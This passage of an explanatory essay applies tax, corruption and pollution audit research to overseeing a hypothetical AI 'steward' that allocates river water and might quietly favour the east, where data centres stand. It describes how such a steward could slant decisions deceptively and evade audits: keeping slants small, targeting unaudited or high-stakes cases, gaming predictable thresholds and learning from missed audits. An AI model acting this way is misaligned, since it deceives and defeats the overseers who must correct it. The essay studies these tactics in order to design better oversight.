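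People audited in person reported more tax afterwards. The increase averaged 42 percent, or $2,500, over two years if the audit began before they had filed their next return, and 21 percent if it began later. Postal audits that began later raised reported tax by 26 percent, or $1,294, in the first year afterwards, but those that began early reduced it by 3 percent in the first year and 6 percent in the second. Returns from 2010 to 2013 gave similar results. Beer and colleagues could not explain why the timing of a postal audit mattered so much. They ruled out differences in the tax issues the letters covered, and think the cause may be psychological.

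Early letters did harm, which suggests that a cheap audit can be worse than none. One possible reason is that people don't take letters seriously. In a survey of people the authority had audited, most of those who had received only letters said they had never been audited. But later letters raised reported tax by more than $2 for every dollar they cost, while early in-person audits raised it by less than $1, even if the $2,500 came in both years. That comparison leaves out the tax that auditors recovered directly and any effect on people who only heard about audits. The groups were also matched rather than randomly drawn, so unmeasured differences between them may explain some of the results.

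*Do Tax Audits Have a Dynamic Impact?* (Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues, 2024) found that depth made a similar difference among Rwandan companies, which the researchers followed for three years after the country's 2015 audits. Comprehensive audits, which were done in person and covered several taxes and years, made companies report more income. Audits of only a few fields of a tax return improved reporting for one year, but then worsened it by more than the initial gain. The researchers suggest that a company that had hidden something in a field the auditors didn't check might conclude that cheating was safer than it had thought.

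Random audits of British taxpayers fit this explanation. *Behavioral Responses to Taxpayer Audits* (Gemmell and Ratto, 2012) found that taxpayers became less honest after auditors found them compliant and more honest after auditors caught them evading. Some of the "compliant" taxpayers may have been evaders whom the auditors missed. Repetition seems to matter as well as depth, though. *One and Done or Repeat Inspections?* (Henning, Kotsogiannis and colleagues, 2025) found that audits led Ugandan firms to report more value-added tax, but the whole increase came from firms audited more than once.

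A steward would be audited far more often than any taxpayer is. If it slanted every decision and slants showed early, 1,000 ten-hour audits would miss about 933 of the slants they examined, compared with 50 for the 100-hour audits. If the steward learned the results, each miss would show it a slant that auditors don't notice. The product p × q doesn't account for what the steward learns from misses, which is another reason to choose longer audits than those that maximize it.

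### A quick look before a deep audit

Overseers could look briefly at many decisions and examine only the suspicious ones in depth. In *Finding out who the crooks are*, Bayer (2004) explains why a tax inspector might work this way. A taxpayer in the model has several possible sources of income, such as a job and a flat that may or may not have a tenant. Honest taxpayers declare every source that paid them, while crooks choose which ones to hide and can spend money on hiding them better. The tax authority decides how hard to look after it receives the return, rather than committing to an audit policy in advance.

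Bayer concludes that a tax inspector should check a taxpayer's sources of income one at a time until some evidence of evasion appears, and then audit all the rest. This brings in more, after costs, than examining all the sources at once. If the inspector discovers hidden rent, the taxpayer must be dishonest, so every other source that supposedly earned nothing deserves a thorough check, whereas a source that turns out to be clean makes the rest less suspicious.

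The method also deters some evasion, because each additional income source an evader hides could trigger the full audit. Bayer thinks this may explain why some craftsmen declare part of their work and do the rest for undeclared cash, even when hiding all of it would pay better than declaring all of it.

Suppose the steward's auditors spend ten hours on a first look and another 90 if they find something odd, such as a reason that counted in the east's favour last season but not in the west's this season. Suppose also that 5 percent of honest decisions and 30 percent of slanted ones look odd, and that auditors recognise half of the slanted decisions they examine further. If the steward is mostly honest, each first look and any follow-up take 14.5 hours on average, so the overseers have time for about 690 first looks. A slanted decision then has a 6.9 percent chance of getting a first look,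 and p × q for the whole process is 0.069 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.010. This is about twice the figure for 100-hour audits chosen at random, so the penalty needed for one decision falls from 200g to less than 100g.

But if the steward slants everything, the follow-ups use so much of the budget that only about 270 first looks are possible, and p × q falls to 0.004. The overseers would at least notice that about 80 of the 270 files looked odd, when they would expect 13 or 14 from an honest steward.

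Slants that look normal are a bigger problem. If only 10 percent of slanted decisions look odd at first, p × q is 0.0034, which is lower than for 100-hour audits chosen at random. To match the random audits, about 15 percent of slanted decisions have to look odd, three times the rate for honest ones. If slants show only after 50 hours, slanted and honest decisions will look odd equally often in a ten-hour first look. In that case p × q drops to 0.0017, and most of the budget goes to first looks that reveal nothing.

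As with any audit based on suspicion, the steward could also learn which decisions pass a predictable first look. If auditors followed up only shares above 57 percent, the steward could give the east 57 percent every season and still keep seven of the ten points it used to gain on average. People who expect audits often plan their evasion to get past them.

Overseers can reduce this risk by sending some randomly chosen decisions straight to a deep audit, however normal they look. If they spent half their hours on these audits and half on first looks and follow-ups, p × q would be at least 0.0025 for a slant that never looked odd and about 0.0077 for one that looked odd 30 percent of the time. Deterring the steward from the slant that never looked odd would then take a penalty of 400g, twice the penalty needed if all the hours went into random 100-hour audits.

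## Can a sample of audits show a slant that no single decision shows?

Each audit judges one decision. If the steward gives the east 56 percent and the blind panel's average is 53, the auditors have nothing to report, because honest experts often differ by more than that. But if the steward's answers average three points above the panel's across a hundred files, chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

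### Averaging the differences

For each audited decision, the auditors subtract the panel's average answer from the steward's. An honest steward will sometimes answer higher than the panel and sometimes lower, for the same reasons that honest people disagree about the same file, so the differences should average close to zero. This holds even if the steward is a better judge than the experts, as long as its extra knowledge favours the west about as often as the east. A slant pushes the differences in one direction, so they don't cancel out.

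Let δ be the average slant and σ the standard deviation of an honest steward's differences, which measures how widely they spread around zero. For the panel that answered 47, 50, 52, 55 and 59, σ is about five points if the steward's judgment varies as much as the experts' does. The average of n differences has a standard deviation of only σ/√n, which is half a point after 100 audits.

Suppose the overseers are willing to accuse an honest steward 5 percent of the time. They should then report a slant only if the average difference is more than 1.64 × σ/√n. To have an 80 percent chance of passing that line, the true slant has to lie a further 0.84 × σ/√n above it. Adding the two and solving for n gives

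n ≈ 6.2 × (σ/δ)².

| Average slant | In percentage points | Audits needed | Time at 100 audits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4σ | 2 | 39 | 5 months |
| 0.25σ | 1.25 | 99 | 1 year |
| 0.1σ | 0.5 | 620 | 6 years |

The steward that always gives the east 60 percent would probably fail within a few audits. Smaller slants are harder to find, because halving the slant quadruples the number of audits needed to find it. A steward that kept its slant to half a percentage point would fail a test based on one year's audits only 26 percent of the time. But over that year it would give the east extra water equal to only 50 whole allocations, compared with 1,000 from the steward that always gives 60 percent.

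These figures apply if the overseers suspect the steward only of favouring the east. If it might favour either region, they need a two-sided test, which raises the 6.2 to about 7.8 and the 99 audits to about 126. A steward that favoured the east in wet years and the west in dry ones could still show an average slant of zero. To detect this, the overseers would have to average the wet and dry years separately, which would leave fewer audits in each group.

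### Why complaints are a poor sample

Choosing files by complaint would be less work for the auditors, since the losing region would find the cases for them. But people complain about the decisions that hurt them most, and even an honest steward makes some of those.

Suppose the west complains whenever the east gets at least five points more than a panel would give it. With an honest steward, this happens in about 16 percent of decisions, and the average difference in those decisions is 7.6 points. With a steward who has a slant of 1.25 points, the average is 7.9. Auditors who saw only complaints would conclude that both stewards were badly biased and could hardly tell them apart. The slanted steward would draw more complaints, in about 23 percent of decisions, but an honest steward would also draw more if the west hired a lawyer who complained more readily.

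A random draw avoids this because a decision's chance of selection doesn't depend on how it turned out. The average of any one sample may be too high or too low, but these errors balance over many draws, so the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the average over all 10,000 decisions.

Complaints are still useful for finding particular mistakes, and an institution can use them alongside random audits. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, the Board of Veterans' Appeals checks a random sample of its draft decisions each month and separately tracks what happens to decisions that veterans appeal to a higher court.

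### Slanting only the decisions that matter

A steward that expects the overseers to average its decisions can slant just a few of them. Suppose it slants 100 of its 10,000 decisions by ten points each. The average slant is then a tenth of a point, or 0.02σ. Detecting it would take about 15,500 audits, which is more than the number of decisions the steward makes in a year.

The overseers would have to catch one of the hundred slanted decisions directly. With 100 random audits, the chance of drawing at least one is about 63 percent. If auditors recognise half of the slanted decisions they examine, the chance of recognising at least one is about 39 percent. Those odds may be acceptable to the steward if the slanted decisions include the ones that determine where the data centres can expand.

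Financial auditors face a similar problem, because a company can hide more money in one large false invoice than in hundreds of small ones. They address it with monetary-unit sampling, which gives every dollar in the accounts, rather than every transaction, the same chance of selection. A $50,000 invoice is then 50 times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one. The European Union has long let the authorities that audit its spending choose between sampling in proportion to size and sampling with equal chances.

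The water steward's overseers could do the same with units of water. Suppose 100 decisions each allocate 50 times as much water as an ordinary one. If the overseers choose 100 audits in proportion to the water at stake, each large decision has a 34 percent chance of being audited, compared with 0.67 percent for each ordinary decision. If the steward slanted all the large decisions, auditors would recognise about 17 of the slants on average.

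Setting audit chances in proportion to the water involved also evens out the penalty needed to deter a single slant. If the steward's gain grows with the amount of water, slanting a large decision is worth 50g, and deterring it would take a penalty of 10,000g if all decisions had the same chance of an audit. With proportional chances, a penalty of about 300g is enough for a single decision of any size.

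The overseers can still estimate an average from such a sample if they correct for the unequal chances of selection. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this when estimating what fraction of a company's total money is misstated. The method multiplies each audited transaction's misstated fraction by its share of the money, then divides by its chance of selection so that transactions likely to be picked don't count too heavily. If the chances are proportional to the money, the two factors cancel, and the plain average of the misstated fractions estimates the misstatement per dollar. For the steward, it would estimate the average slant per unit of water.

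An auditor who wanted complete certainty would have to start with the largest transactions and continue until the rest were too small to matter. In the water example, leaving less than 5 percent of the water unchecked would take more than 9,000 audits. Shekhar and colleagues show that accepting a small chance of error, such as 1 percent, allows auditors to stop much earlier. They can also use an AI system's guesses about which transactions are wrong. If the guesses turn out to be unrelated to what the auditors find, the method learns to ignore them. (Like Townsend, they assume that an audit always reveals the truth.)

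Weighting audits by stakes lets the steward predict where most of them will fall, because it can identify high-stakes decisions as easily as the overseers can. An ordinary decision's chance of being audited drops by a third, and the steward can move its slant to those decisions.

The overseers may also measure the stakes wrongly. A small allocation to a new canal beside the data centres might be worth 50g to the steward. If audits were chosen by stakes, deterring that slant would take a penalty of about 15,000g, compared with 10,000g if every decision had the same chance of an audit. Ideally, the chance of an audit would depend on what the steward stands to gain, but the overseers don't know that. A reasonable compromise is to choose half the audits by stakes and half with equal chances. Large decisions would then have about a 17 percent chance of an audit, and ordinary ones 0.84 percent.

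### Fixing how often the steward may give each answer

The overseers could also limit the slant without audits. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows that people have less reason to misreport what they want when many similar decisions are linked.

In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, two people choose between two options, and each may prefer either one strongly or weakly. If asked about a single decision, both would claim to care strongly. But suppose there are many such decisions, and each person must report each of the four possible preferences on a quarter of them. Claiming to care strongly about one decision then leaves one fewer strong claim for decisions the person may care about more, so people do best by being as truthful as the quota allows. They still have to misreport sometimes, because their real preferences won't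 divide exactly into quarters. Jackson and Sonnenschein put the share of forced misreports on the order of 1/√K for K decisions, or roughly a tenth for 100 decisions and a hundredth for 10,000.

For the river, a quota might require the steward to set a quarter of its shares in each of four bands: 40 to 45, 45 to 50, 50 to 55 and 55 to 60. A steward that preferred 60 every time could then choose only which decisions got the high shares. If it valued extra eastern water equally in every season, it would lose nothing by giving the high shares to the seasons when the east needed the water most.

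Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023) study this kind of bias in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*. In their main example, a chief executive has to cut staff and relies on a division manager's evaluations. The manager cares about the company's value but also has a preference, unknown to the executive, about the division's size. If the executive commits to dismissing 10 percent of the division whatever the evaluations show, the manager can't affect how many people are dismissed, so the best use of the evaluations is to identify the right people. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a quota of this kind gives the best worst-case result when the executive knows neither the manager's bias nor which evaluations are possible.

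This works because the manager's bias depends only on how many people go, whereas the steward's could depend on the case. If the data centres need extra water mainly in hot summers, the steward could save its high shares for those summers and still meet the quota exactly. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) finds that rankings and quotas can make an agent with unknown preferences behave "as if they shared the principal's preferences". For a ranking, though, both sides must want higher answers in the same cases. A grading curve corrects a teacher who is biased toward high grades but still wants the best students to get the best grades, but it wouldn't stop a teacher from favouring a nephew.

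Frankel also considers a looser rule that fixes only the average. A school might let a teacher give any grades as long as the class average is 3.0, and the overseers might let the steward choose any shares that average 50 percent. This leaves an honest steward more freedom and works well against a constant bias toward the east. But it would work poorly if the steward preferred extreme shares or always split the water evenly.

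The main objection to quotas is that the cases may really differ from what the overseers expected. In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) consider a class in which most students deserve an A, and prove limits on the damage a mistaken quota can do. If a doctor must follow a quota when prescribing one of three drugs to each of 200 patients, the expected share who get the wrong drug is at most 10 percent. If the doctor has many patients and the quota underestimates the need for one drug by one percentage point, fewer than 2 percent get the wrong drug.

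Those limits are reassuring only if the quota is nearly right. Suppose a long drought in the east changes the best shares from an even spread between 40 and 60 to an even spread between 50 and 60. The quota still requires half of the shares to be below 50. An honest steward could meet it by giving the lowest shares to the cases where the east needed least, but three quarters of its decisions would then be in the wrong band, because filling the two lowest bands also pushes other decisions down. Ball and Kattwinkel call this a "cascade of lies". The east would lose five points on average, half as much as the slanted steward used to take from the west.

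Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that the decisions are independent and that everyone knows in advance how often each preference occurs. Neither assumption is safe for a river, where a drought can last for years. The steward also decides one season at a time, so it might use up its high shares before the driest month arrives.

A more flexible rule could respond to the steward's record. In *A Delegation Approach to Regulating Hiring Discrimination*, Martellini and Menzio (2023) model a firm that is biased against one group of applicants but knows better than the regulator how good each applicant is. They find quotas "excessively restrictive". Under their best rule, hiring from the disfavoured group gives the firm more freedom later, and passing over those applicants makes the regulator take over sooner. The regulator always takes over eventually, and then hires only from the disfavoured group,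 whatever the applicants' quality. The river's overseers could likewise give a steward more latitude after it had favoured the west, but they would have to know that it was biased towards the east, and they would eventually have to divide the water themselves.

Random audits handle changing conditions better than a quota does. In a drought, the panel's answers rise along with an honest steward's, so the difference between them stays near zero and the steward still passes. Overseers could use a rough quota as an alarm instead of a rule. If the east's average share rose well above 50 percent, they could do more audits to find out why.

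### Testing the same steward again and again

An honest steward has a 5 percent chance of failing one test. If the overseers run a separate test every year for ten years, it has a 40 percent chance of failing at least once. Testing for many possible aims has the same effect. If auditors test whether the steward's differences depend on each of 20 unrelated features, such as farm size or the party that runs the local council, an honest steward has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one test.

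Testing after every audit and stopping at the first bad result is worse still. The running average fluctuates by chance, so even an honest steward would be certain to cross the 5 percent significance threshold eventually.

Statisticians avoid this with a confidence sequence, a range of plausible values that they update after each observation and that has, say, a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at every update. Shekhar and colleagues build theirs from imaginary bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that each audit will show the steward favouring the east, at odds that would be fair if the steward's average slant were zero. If the average slant is zero, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however many audits there are. The overseers can therefore check the gambler's total whenever they like and report a slant if it reaches $20.

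Election officials can use the same idea when they check a sample of ballots against a reported result. *RiLACS* (2021) proves that they can continue sampling for extra assurance without raising the risk of confirming a wrong result above the limit they set. A method that allows this usually takes more audits to find a given slant than a single test on a date fixed in advance.

### When the panel leans too

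The average difference measures the steward's lean relative to the panel's. If both favour the east by two points, the steward passes. If the panel favours the west by one point and the steward is honest, the steward has a 64 percent chance of failing after 100 audits and is almost certain to fail after 620. More audits make this mistake more likely because they measure the gap between steward and panel more precisely but don't show which of them is wrong.

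Part of the remedy is to use different experts for different audits. Suppose that experts' leanings have a standard deviation of two points. If the same five people judge every file, their average lean will typically be about 0.9 points, and it will affect every comparison. With five new experts for each of 100 audits, the typical average lean falls to about 0.1 points. Few countries have 500 river experts, but even a pool of 50 would reduce it to about 0.3.

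New experts don't help if the whole profession has the same slant. Hydrologists might all have learned a method that underestimates how much water eastern soils lose. A steward that had noticed this would be right to give the east more than the panel did, year after year. The experts might also prepare their answers with an AI model related to the steward, and could then share its slant without knowing it.

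Random sampling helps little when reviewers measure errors poorly, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals shows. For nearly 15 years, staff attorneys checked a random 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft opinions for legal errors. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied nearly 600,000 cases and found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or courts reversed the Board. Internal records suggested that this was because the programme also had to produce a figure for the Board's accuracy, and meeting that target conflicted with correcting errors. The Board reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018, but a Stanford commentary, SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, disputes that figure. A random sample can accurately estimate how many errors reviewers would report across all decisions, even if they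 overlook most of the errors.

The steward's overseers can check their panel by giving it some altered files. If the experts' answers change when only the data centres are moved, the experts have a slant of their own. The auditors can also average the results of the swap test for any feature they think to move. This compares the steward with itself, which removes the effect of the panel's slant and most of the honest disagreement, so far fewer audits are needed.

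## Do random audits change how taxpayers and officials behave?

The penalties and sample sizes worked out so far assume that a decision-maker responds to the chance of an audit. Tax offices can test whether people do by choosing at random whom to audit or threaten with an audit. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so any large difference in their later behavior is probably due to the audit or the threat.

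### Threats by letter

The Danish tax authority took more than 40,000 taxpayers, thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and left the other half alone. The following year it wrote to randomly chosen employees from both halves, telling some that it would certainly audit their next return and others that the chance was 50 percent. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) describe the results in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*

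The auditors found almost no evasion on income that someone else, such as an employer, had already reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. People who had been audited declared more self-reported income the next year, but no more of the income that others reported. The letters also raised self-reported income, and those that promised a certain audit raised it more than those that gave a 50 percent chance of one.

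The tax authority can compare an employer's report with the tax return, so a false figure is unlikely to succeed and an audit adds almost nothing. The water steward's overseers have no comparable report on the best eastern share, and they would have little need for a steward if they did.

Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2019), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, tested more closely whether the odds of an audit matter. They worked with Uruguay's tax authority, whose letters reached 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Value-added tax (VAT) invoices there were on paper, so the authority could check them only through an audit. Some firms received a routine letter. Others received the same letter with a paragraph adding one of three messages: the chance of an audit within three years and the usual penalty, a warning that evading taxes doubles the chance of an audit, or a list of the schools and patrol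 cars the country could afford if people evaded less.

The researchers calculated the figures in each letter from a random sample of fifty similar firms so they could truthfully quote different odds to different firms. Small samples differ a lot, so some letters gave the chance of an audit as 2 percent and others as 25 percent. The quoted penalties ranged from 15 to 68 percent of the evaded tax.

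Firms that received these figures paid 7.0 percent more VAT over the next year than firms with the routine letter. If Uruguayan firms evade about 26 percent of the tax, as an earlier estimate suggests, evasion fell by roughly a quarter. The warning about doubled audit chances worked equally well. In the second year, the effect of the figures was half as large and could have been due to chance.

The size of the stated chance of an audit made no measurable difference to tax payments. Bergolo and colleagues calibrated the standard economic model of tax evasion, which predicted that each extra percentage point would raise payments by about 4.5 percent. Their actual estimate was slightly below zero, and the data make an increase above 0.4 percent unlikely.

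In a survey nine months later, firms that had received no information about audits put their chance of being audited at 41 percent on average, when it was really about 12 percent. Firms that had received the figures put it at 35 percent. The letters had therefore made audits seem less likely and still increased payments. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that the mention of audits frightens firms into paying, whatever the odds.

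The evidence against the standard model is stronger than the evidence that firms ignore the odds of an audit. An effect of 0.4 percent per percentage point would add up to about 9 percent between the letters giving the lowest and highest odds, more than the average effect of the letter itself. In a separate group of 4,048 firms that the authority considered risky, half learned that their chance of an audit the next year was 25 percent and half that it was 50 percent. The firms given the higher figure are estimated to have paid about 5 percent more, though this could also be due to chance. Part of the response may have been unrelated to audits, because the letter about schools and patrol cars raised payments by 5.1 percent in the first year. The survey evidence is also limited, since only about a quarter of the invited firms started the survey.

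A tax office benefits when firms think an audit is more than three times as likely as it is. A steward would have little chance to make that mistake if its overseers announced the audit probability and then held a public draw. If it calculated the odds correctly, a 1 percent chance of an audit would deter it only as much as a 1 percent chance warrants. Fear of audits in general might deter a steward that behaved like the Uruguayan firms, but in that case doubling the number of audits might add almost no deterrence.

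### How long an audit keeps working

The British tax authority has long audited some people at random, partly to learn how common evasion is. It tells them they are being audited but not that they were chosen at random. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019) studied more than 53,000 of these audits from 1998 to 2009 in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*. The people audited were those who have to file their own tax returns, such as landlords and the self-employed. More than one in three had reported too little. As in Denmark, third-party reporting was associated with smaller amounts of evasion, but it did not predict whether someone evaded at all.

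The audits raised the tax people reported for at least five years, and the extra tax over those five years came to 1.5 times what the audits had recovered directly. In the published version, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) attribute 60 to 65 percent of the revenue from an audit to this later change in reporting.

Advani and colleagues worked out what different explanations of an audit's effect on later tax returns would predict. If an audit made people expect a heavier penalty, its effect should be permanent. If it made them think evasion was easier to detect, the effect should fade at the same rate for every kind of income. But an audit also shows the tax office what someone really earns, which makes later false returns easier to spot. In that case, the effect should fade fastest for incomes that change a lot from year to year, because the office's information soon goes out of date. People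 whose returns were correct shouldn't respond, since the office has learned nothing new about them.

The British data fit this last explanation. The effect lasted a long time for stable sources of income but quickly disappeared for volatile ones. Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour, and they did so whether or not they had to pay a penalty. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* also found a lasting effect on reported income in Italy, but only when the authority assessed additional income. The Italian authority had not chosen whom to audit at random, so the study had to compare audited taxpayers with similar taxpayers who had not been audited.

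The British result also casts doubt on Gemmell and Ratto's finding that taxpayers became less honest after a clean audit. Gemmell and Ratto used less data from the same programme, and compared people with clean audits to a random mix of honest and dishonest taxpayers. Advani and colleagues compared people who had received a given result with people who would get the same result in a later audit, and found no drop in honesty. At least when audits are this thorough, one that misses something may do less harm than the evidence on postal audits suggests.

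If audits work by providing information, a steward's overseers should consider how much of that information will remain useful after the audit. One season's reservoir readings, like a volatile income, are a poor guide to the next season. A preference for data centres is more stable, like a salary, so auditors who found it could test for it in every later decision. The steward would then have difficulty acting on it again, even without a penalty. A clean audit would not give auditors a known preference to test for.

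In the British programme, local teams never carried out about a third of the random audits on their lists, mainly because they lacked the resources. If the river's overseers also skipped a third of their audits, the audit probability would fall from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent, and the penalty needed to deter a single slanted decision would rise from 200 to 300 times the steward's gain.

### What a dollar of auditing buys

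American data cover a longer period. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) studied people the US tax authority had picked at random for research audits of their 2006 to 2014 returns. It matched each of them with an unaudited person of similar income and followed both for up to 14 years. The average audit recovered $1,026 and raised later tax payments by about $300 a year, with no clear decline over the period. After discounting at 3 percent a year, the later payments were worth 3.2 times the amount the audit recovered.

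Over the first five years, the American result agrees well with the British one, since five years at about 30 percent also add up to 1.5 times. After that, the British effect fades while the American one persists, though the American estimates become less precise in the last few years.

Boning and colleagues then estimated the return on additional in-person audits. An extra dollar spent auditing people between the 90th and 99th percentiles of income recovers about $3 directly, and more than $12 once the extra tax they pay in later years is included. The total for people in the bottom half is about $5. Audits of richer people take longer and cost more, but they recover enough additional tax to be the better investment.

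These totals assume that ordinary audits, which target suspicious returns, change later behaviour in the same proportion as random ones. When the researchers compared people who had ordinary audits with similar people who hadn't, later payments were worth about 2.5 times the original sum instead of 3.2. The results for high earners also depend on the statistical method. An earlier study of the same programme found that audits made the top fifth of earners pay less. Boning and colleagues attribute that finding to a mismatch between the audited people and the comparison group. Their own estimates of deterrence for the top 1 percent are too imprecise to show whether the effect is positive.

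Nobody can state the return on auditing a steward in dollars of tax, but the American audits show how far wages alone can understate the cost. Wages for the hours auditors spent on cases made up only a fifth of the total. The rest included management, buildings, computers and the time auditors spent on other things. If the river's overseers had similar overheads, 10,000 hours of auditing would cost about five times the wages for those hours.

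### Officials who spend public money

A steward resembles an official more than a taxpayer, because it makes decisions about other people's resources. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied officials in about 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Each village's project normally had a 4 percent chance of a central government audit. Before construction began, officials in randomly selected villages learned that an audit was certain and that the village would hear the results at a public meeting.

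Olken measured how much money went missing by having engineers dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much material each road contained. His team also asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages, then compared the likely cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. Some material disappears even in honest construction, so he built short test roads to measure this loss. The missing share was 27.7 percent in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2 percent in villages certain to be audited.

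That is a reduction of almost a third, in a setting where corruption was common. But it took a 25-fold increase in the chance of an audit. Even when officials knew auditors were coming, they still let nearly a fifth of the money go missing. Olken's explanation is that being audited did not guarantee punishment. Many of the violations auditors found were procedural, and the evidence was rarely strong enough to prosecute. In the steward's terms, p had risen to 1, but q and the likely penalty remained low.

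Brazil chose municipalities by public lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. Because a municipality could be drawn more than once, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares places that had already been audited with places facing their first audit. An earlier audit reduced corruption by 8 percent and made later legal action 20 percent more likely. In the paper's model, most of the reduction comes from politicians' fear of costs such as prosecution, and less from fear of losing an election. The 8 percent figure leaves out any corruption that the lottery prevented everywhere, because every municipality compared was in the lottery.

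In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) measured the effect of the threat of an audit. The Brazilian government told a randomly chosen group of municipalities that it would audit a quarter of them the following year, which raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points. Auditors later found fewer procurement irregularities in these municipalities than in the comparison group. Audits can therefore deter officials who have not yet been caught, as the steward's overseers hope. However, the municipalities' chance of an audit was 25 times the steward's, and they knew which year the higher risk applied to.

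### When inspectors choose better than chance

Random inspections had much less effect in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where environmental officials normally decided which factories to visit. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the state's environmental regulator, which doubled the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories. These factories complied with the pollution limits only slightly more often.

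The probable reason is that the extra visits, which were random, found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves. Officials had some idea of which factories were the dirtiest. The regulator reserved its heavy penalties for extreme cases, so most of what the extra visits uncovered had few consequences. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

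The factor of three depends on the model and on how much the officials knew before inspecting. A steward's overseers would know less, because they can't detect a slant in its decisions from outside, as officials might smell a factory's pollution from the road. A steward that stays within the margin of reasonableness also never does anything as conspicuous as emitting several times the legal limit. The case for letting inspectors choose what to inspect is therefore weaker for a steward than for a factory.

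The other half of the explanation should worry the overseers more. If auditors found that the steward had given the east three points too many, a government that depended on the steward might well decide that three points were not worth a dispute. The steward would then learn that small slants carry no penalty, however often it was audited.

### Checking the auditors

An earlier experiment in Gujarat tried to make auditors more honest instead of making audits more frequent. The state required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors reported only 7 percent of factories as over the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59 percent actually were. Auditors often reported readings just below the limit.

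For about half of the 473 factories in the experiment, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a common fund. Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the auditors' readings, chosen at random, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit. The factories also polluted less, although the limits and penalties had not changed.

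Because the new rules were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to the repeated readings. But better information seems to have mattered more than extra visits, because the regulator could act on reports it could trust.

The steward's overseers could adopt most of this package. They could assign experts to cases at random, pay them the same whatever they found and have a second team redo a fifth of the audits. With a budget of 10,000 hours and 100 hours per audit, the rechecks would reduce the number of cases audited from 100 to about 83, and the penalty needed to deter a single slant would rise from 200 to 240 times the gain. The rechecks would offset this increase if they made auditors careful enough to recognise 60 percent of slants instead of 50 percent.

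But an engineer who repeats a smoke reading expects nearly the same number. A second team could repeat some parts of a deep audit in that way, such as the gauge readings or the data-centre swap. However, if a second panel of experts chose 51 percent where the first chose 54, nobody could tell whether either had been careless. Bonuses for agreement might even encourage experts to guess what their colleagues would say.

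### Decisions that leave no record

Audits seem to change behaviour most when an auditor can check a claim against independent evidence, such as the gravel in a road or a bank statement. In the studies of officials, audits did little to improve decisions for which no such evidence existed.

One of these decisions was whom to hire. In the Indonesian villages where an audit was certain, more relatives of the officials in charge got paid work on the road. Olken took this as a sign that officials who could steal less had found another way to benefit. Relatives could do the work as well as anyone else, and the accounts were correct if they really did it. To object, an auditor would have had to show that someone else should have had the job. The audits therefore increased a kind of favoritism that stayed within the margin of reasonable decisions.

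Zamboni and Litschig's results from Brazil support the same conclusion, though less clearly. A higher risk of audit improved how municipalities bought goods and services, where auditors had contracts and bids to examine, but it had no detectable effect on the quality of basic health care. Good care is partly a matter of judgment, so this fits the idea that audits need records. But the higher risk also had no detectable effect on how well municipalities followed the rules of Bolsa Família, a national programme that gives money to poor families, even though auditors can check much of that against files. Records may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for an audit to change behaviour.

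The steward reports facts, such as reservoir levels and crop surveys, which auditors can check against the originals, and then decides how much weight to give each. Judging by the evidence on people, audits would probably keep the reported facts accurate and have less effect on the weights. A steward that responded as the village officials did might even slant the weights more because it could no longer misstate the facts.

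The data-centre swap would give the steward's overseers something that Olken's auditors lacked, a record of what the decision would otherwise have been.

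## How do people who expect audits adapt to them?

When auditors find less wrongdoing after audits become more likely, people may be committing less of it or just hiding it better. The Brazilian procurement study, for instance, could count only the irregularities that auditors noticed. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the audits.

### What random tax audits missed

That kind of evidence became available after 2008, when the US government began cracking down on secret foreign bank accounts. Banks facing legal action handed over records on their American customers, and the tax authority let people who came forward pay penalties instead of facing prosecution. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) used these records and disclosures to check the authority's random audits of tax returns for 2006 to 2013.

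The 50,020 people who joined the disclosure programmes had probably been hiding money abroad, and so had the 31,752 who first reported an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011. The tax authority had happened to audit 187 first-time reporters of foreign accounts before they came forward, and its auditors had noticed a problem with those accounts in fewer than five cases. The auditors weren't specifically checking foreign accounts at first, but even after they began to, they flagged fewer than five of the 41 people they audited from the second group.

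These numbers are small, and the lists would leave out anyone auditors had caught earlier, since that person would no longer have been hiding an account. The researchers therefore also looked at the whole population. Nearly 7 percent of the top 0.01 percent of earners appeared on one of the lists, far more than the random audits implied.

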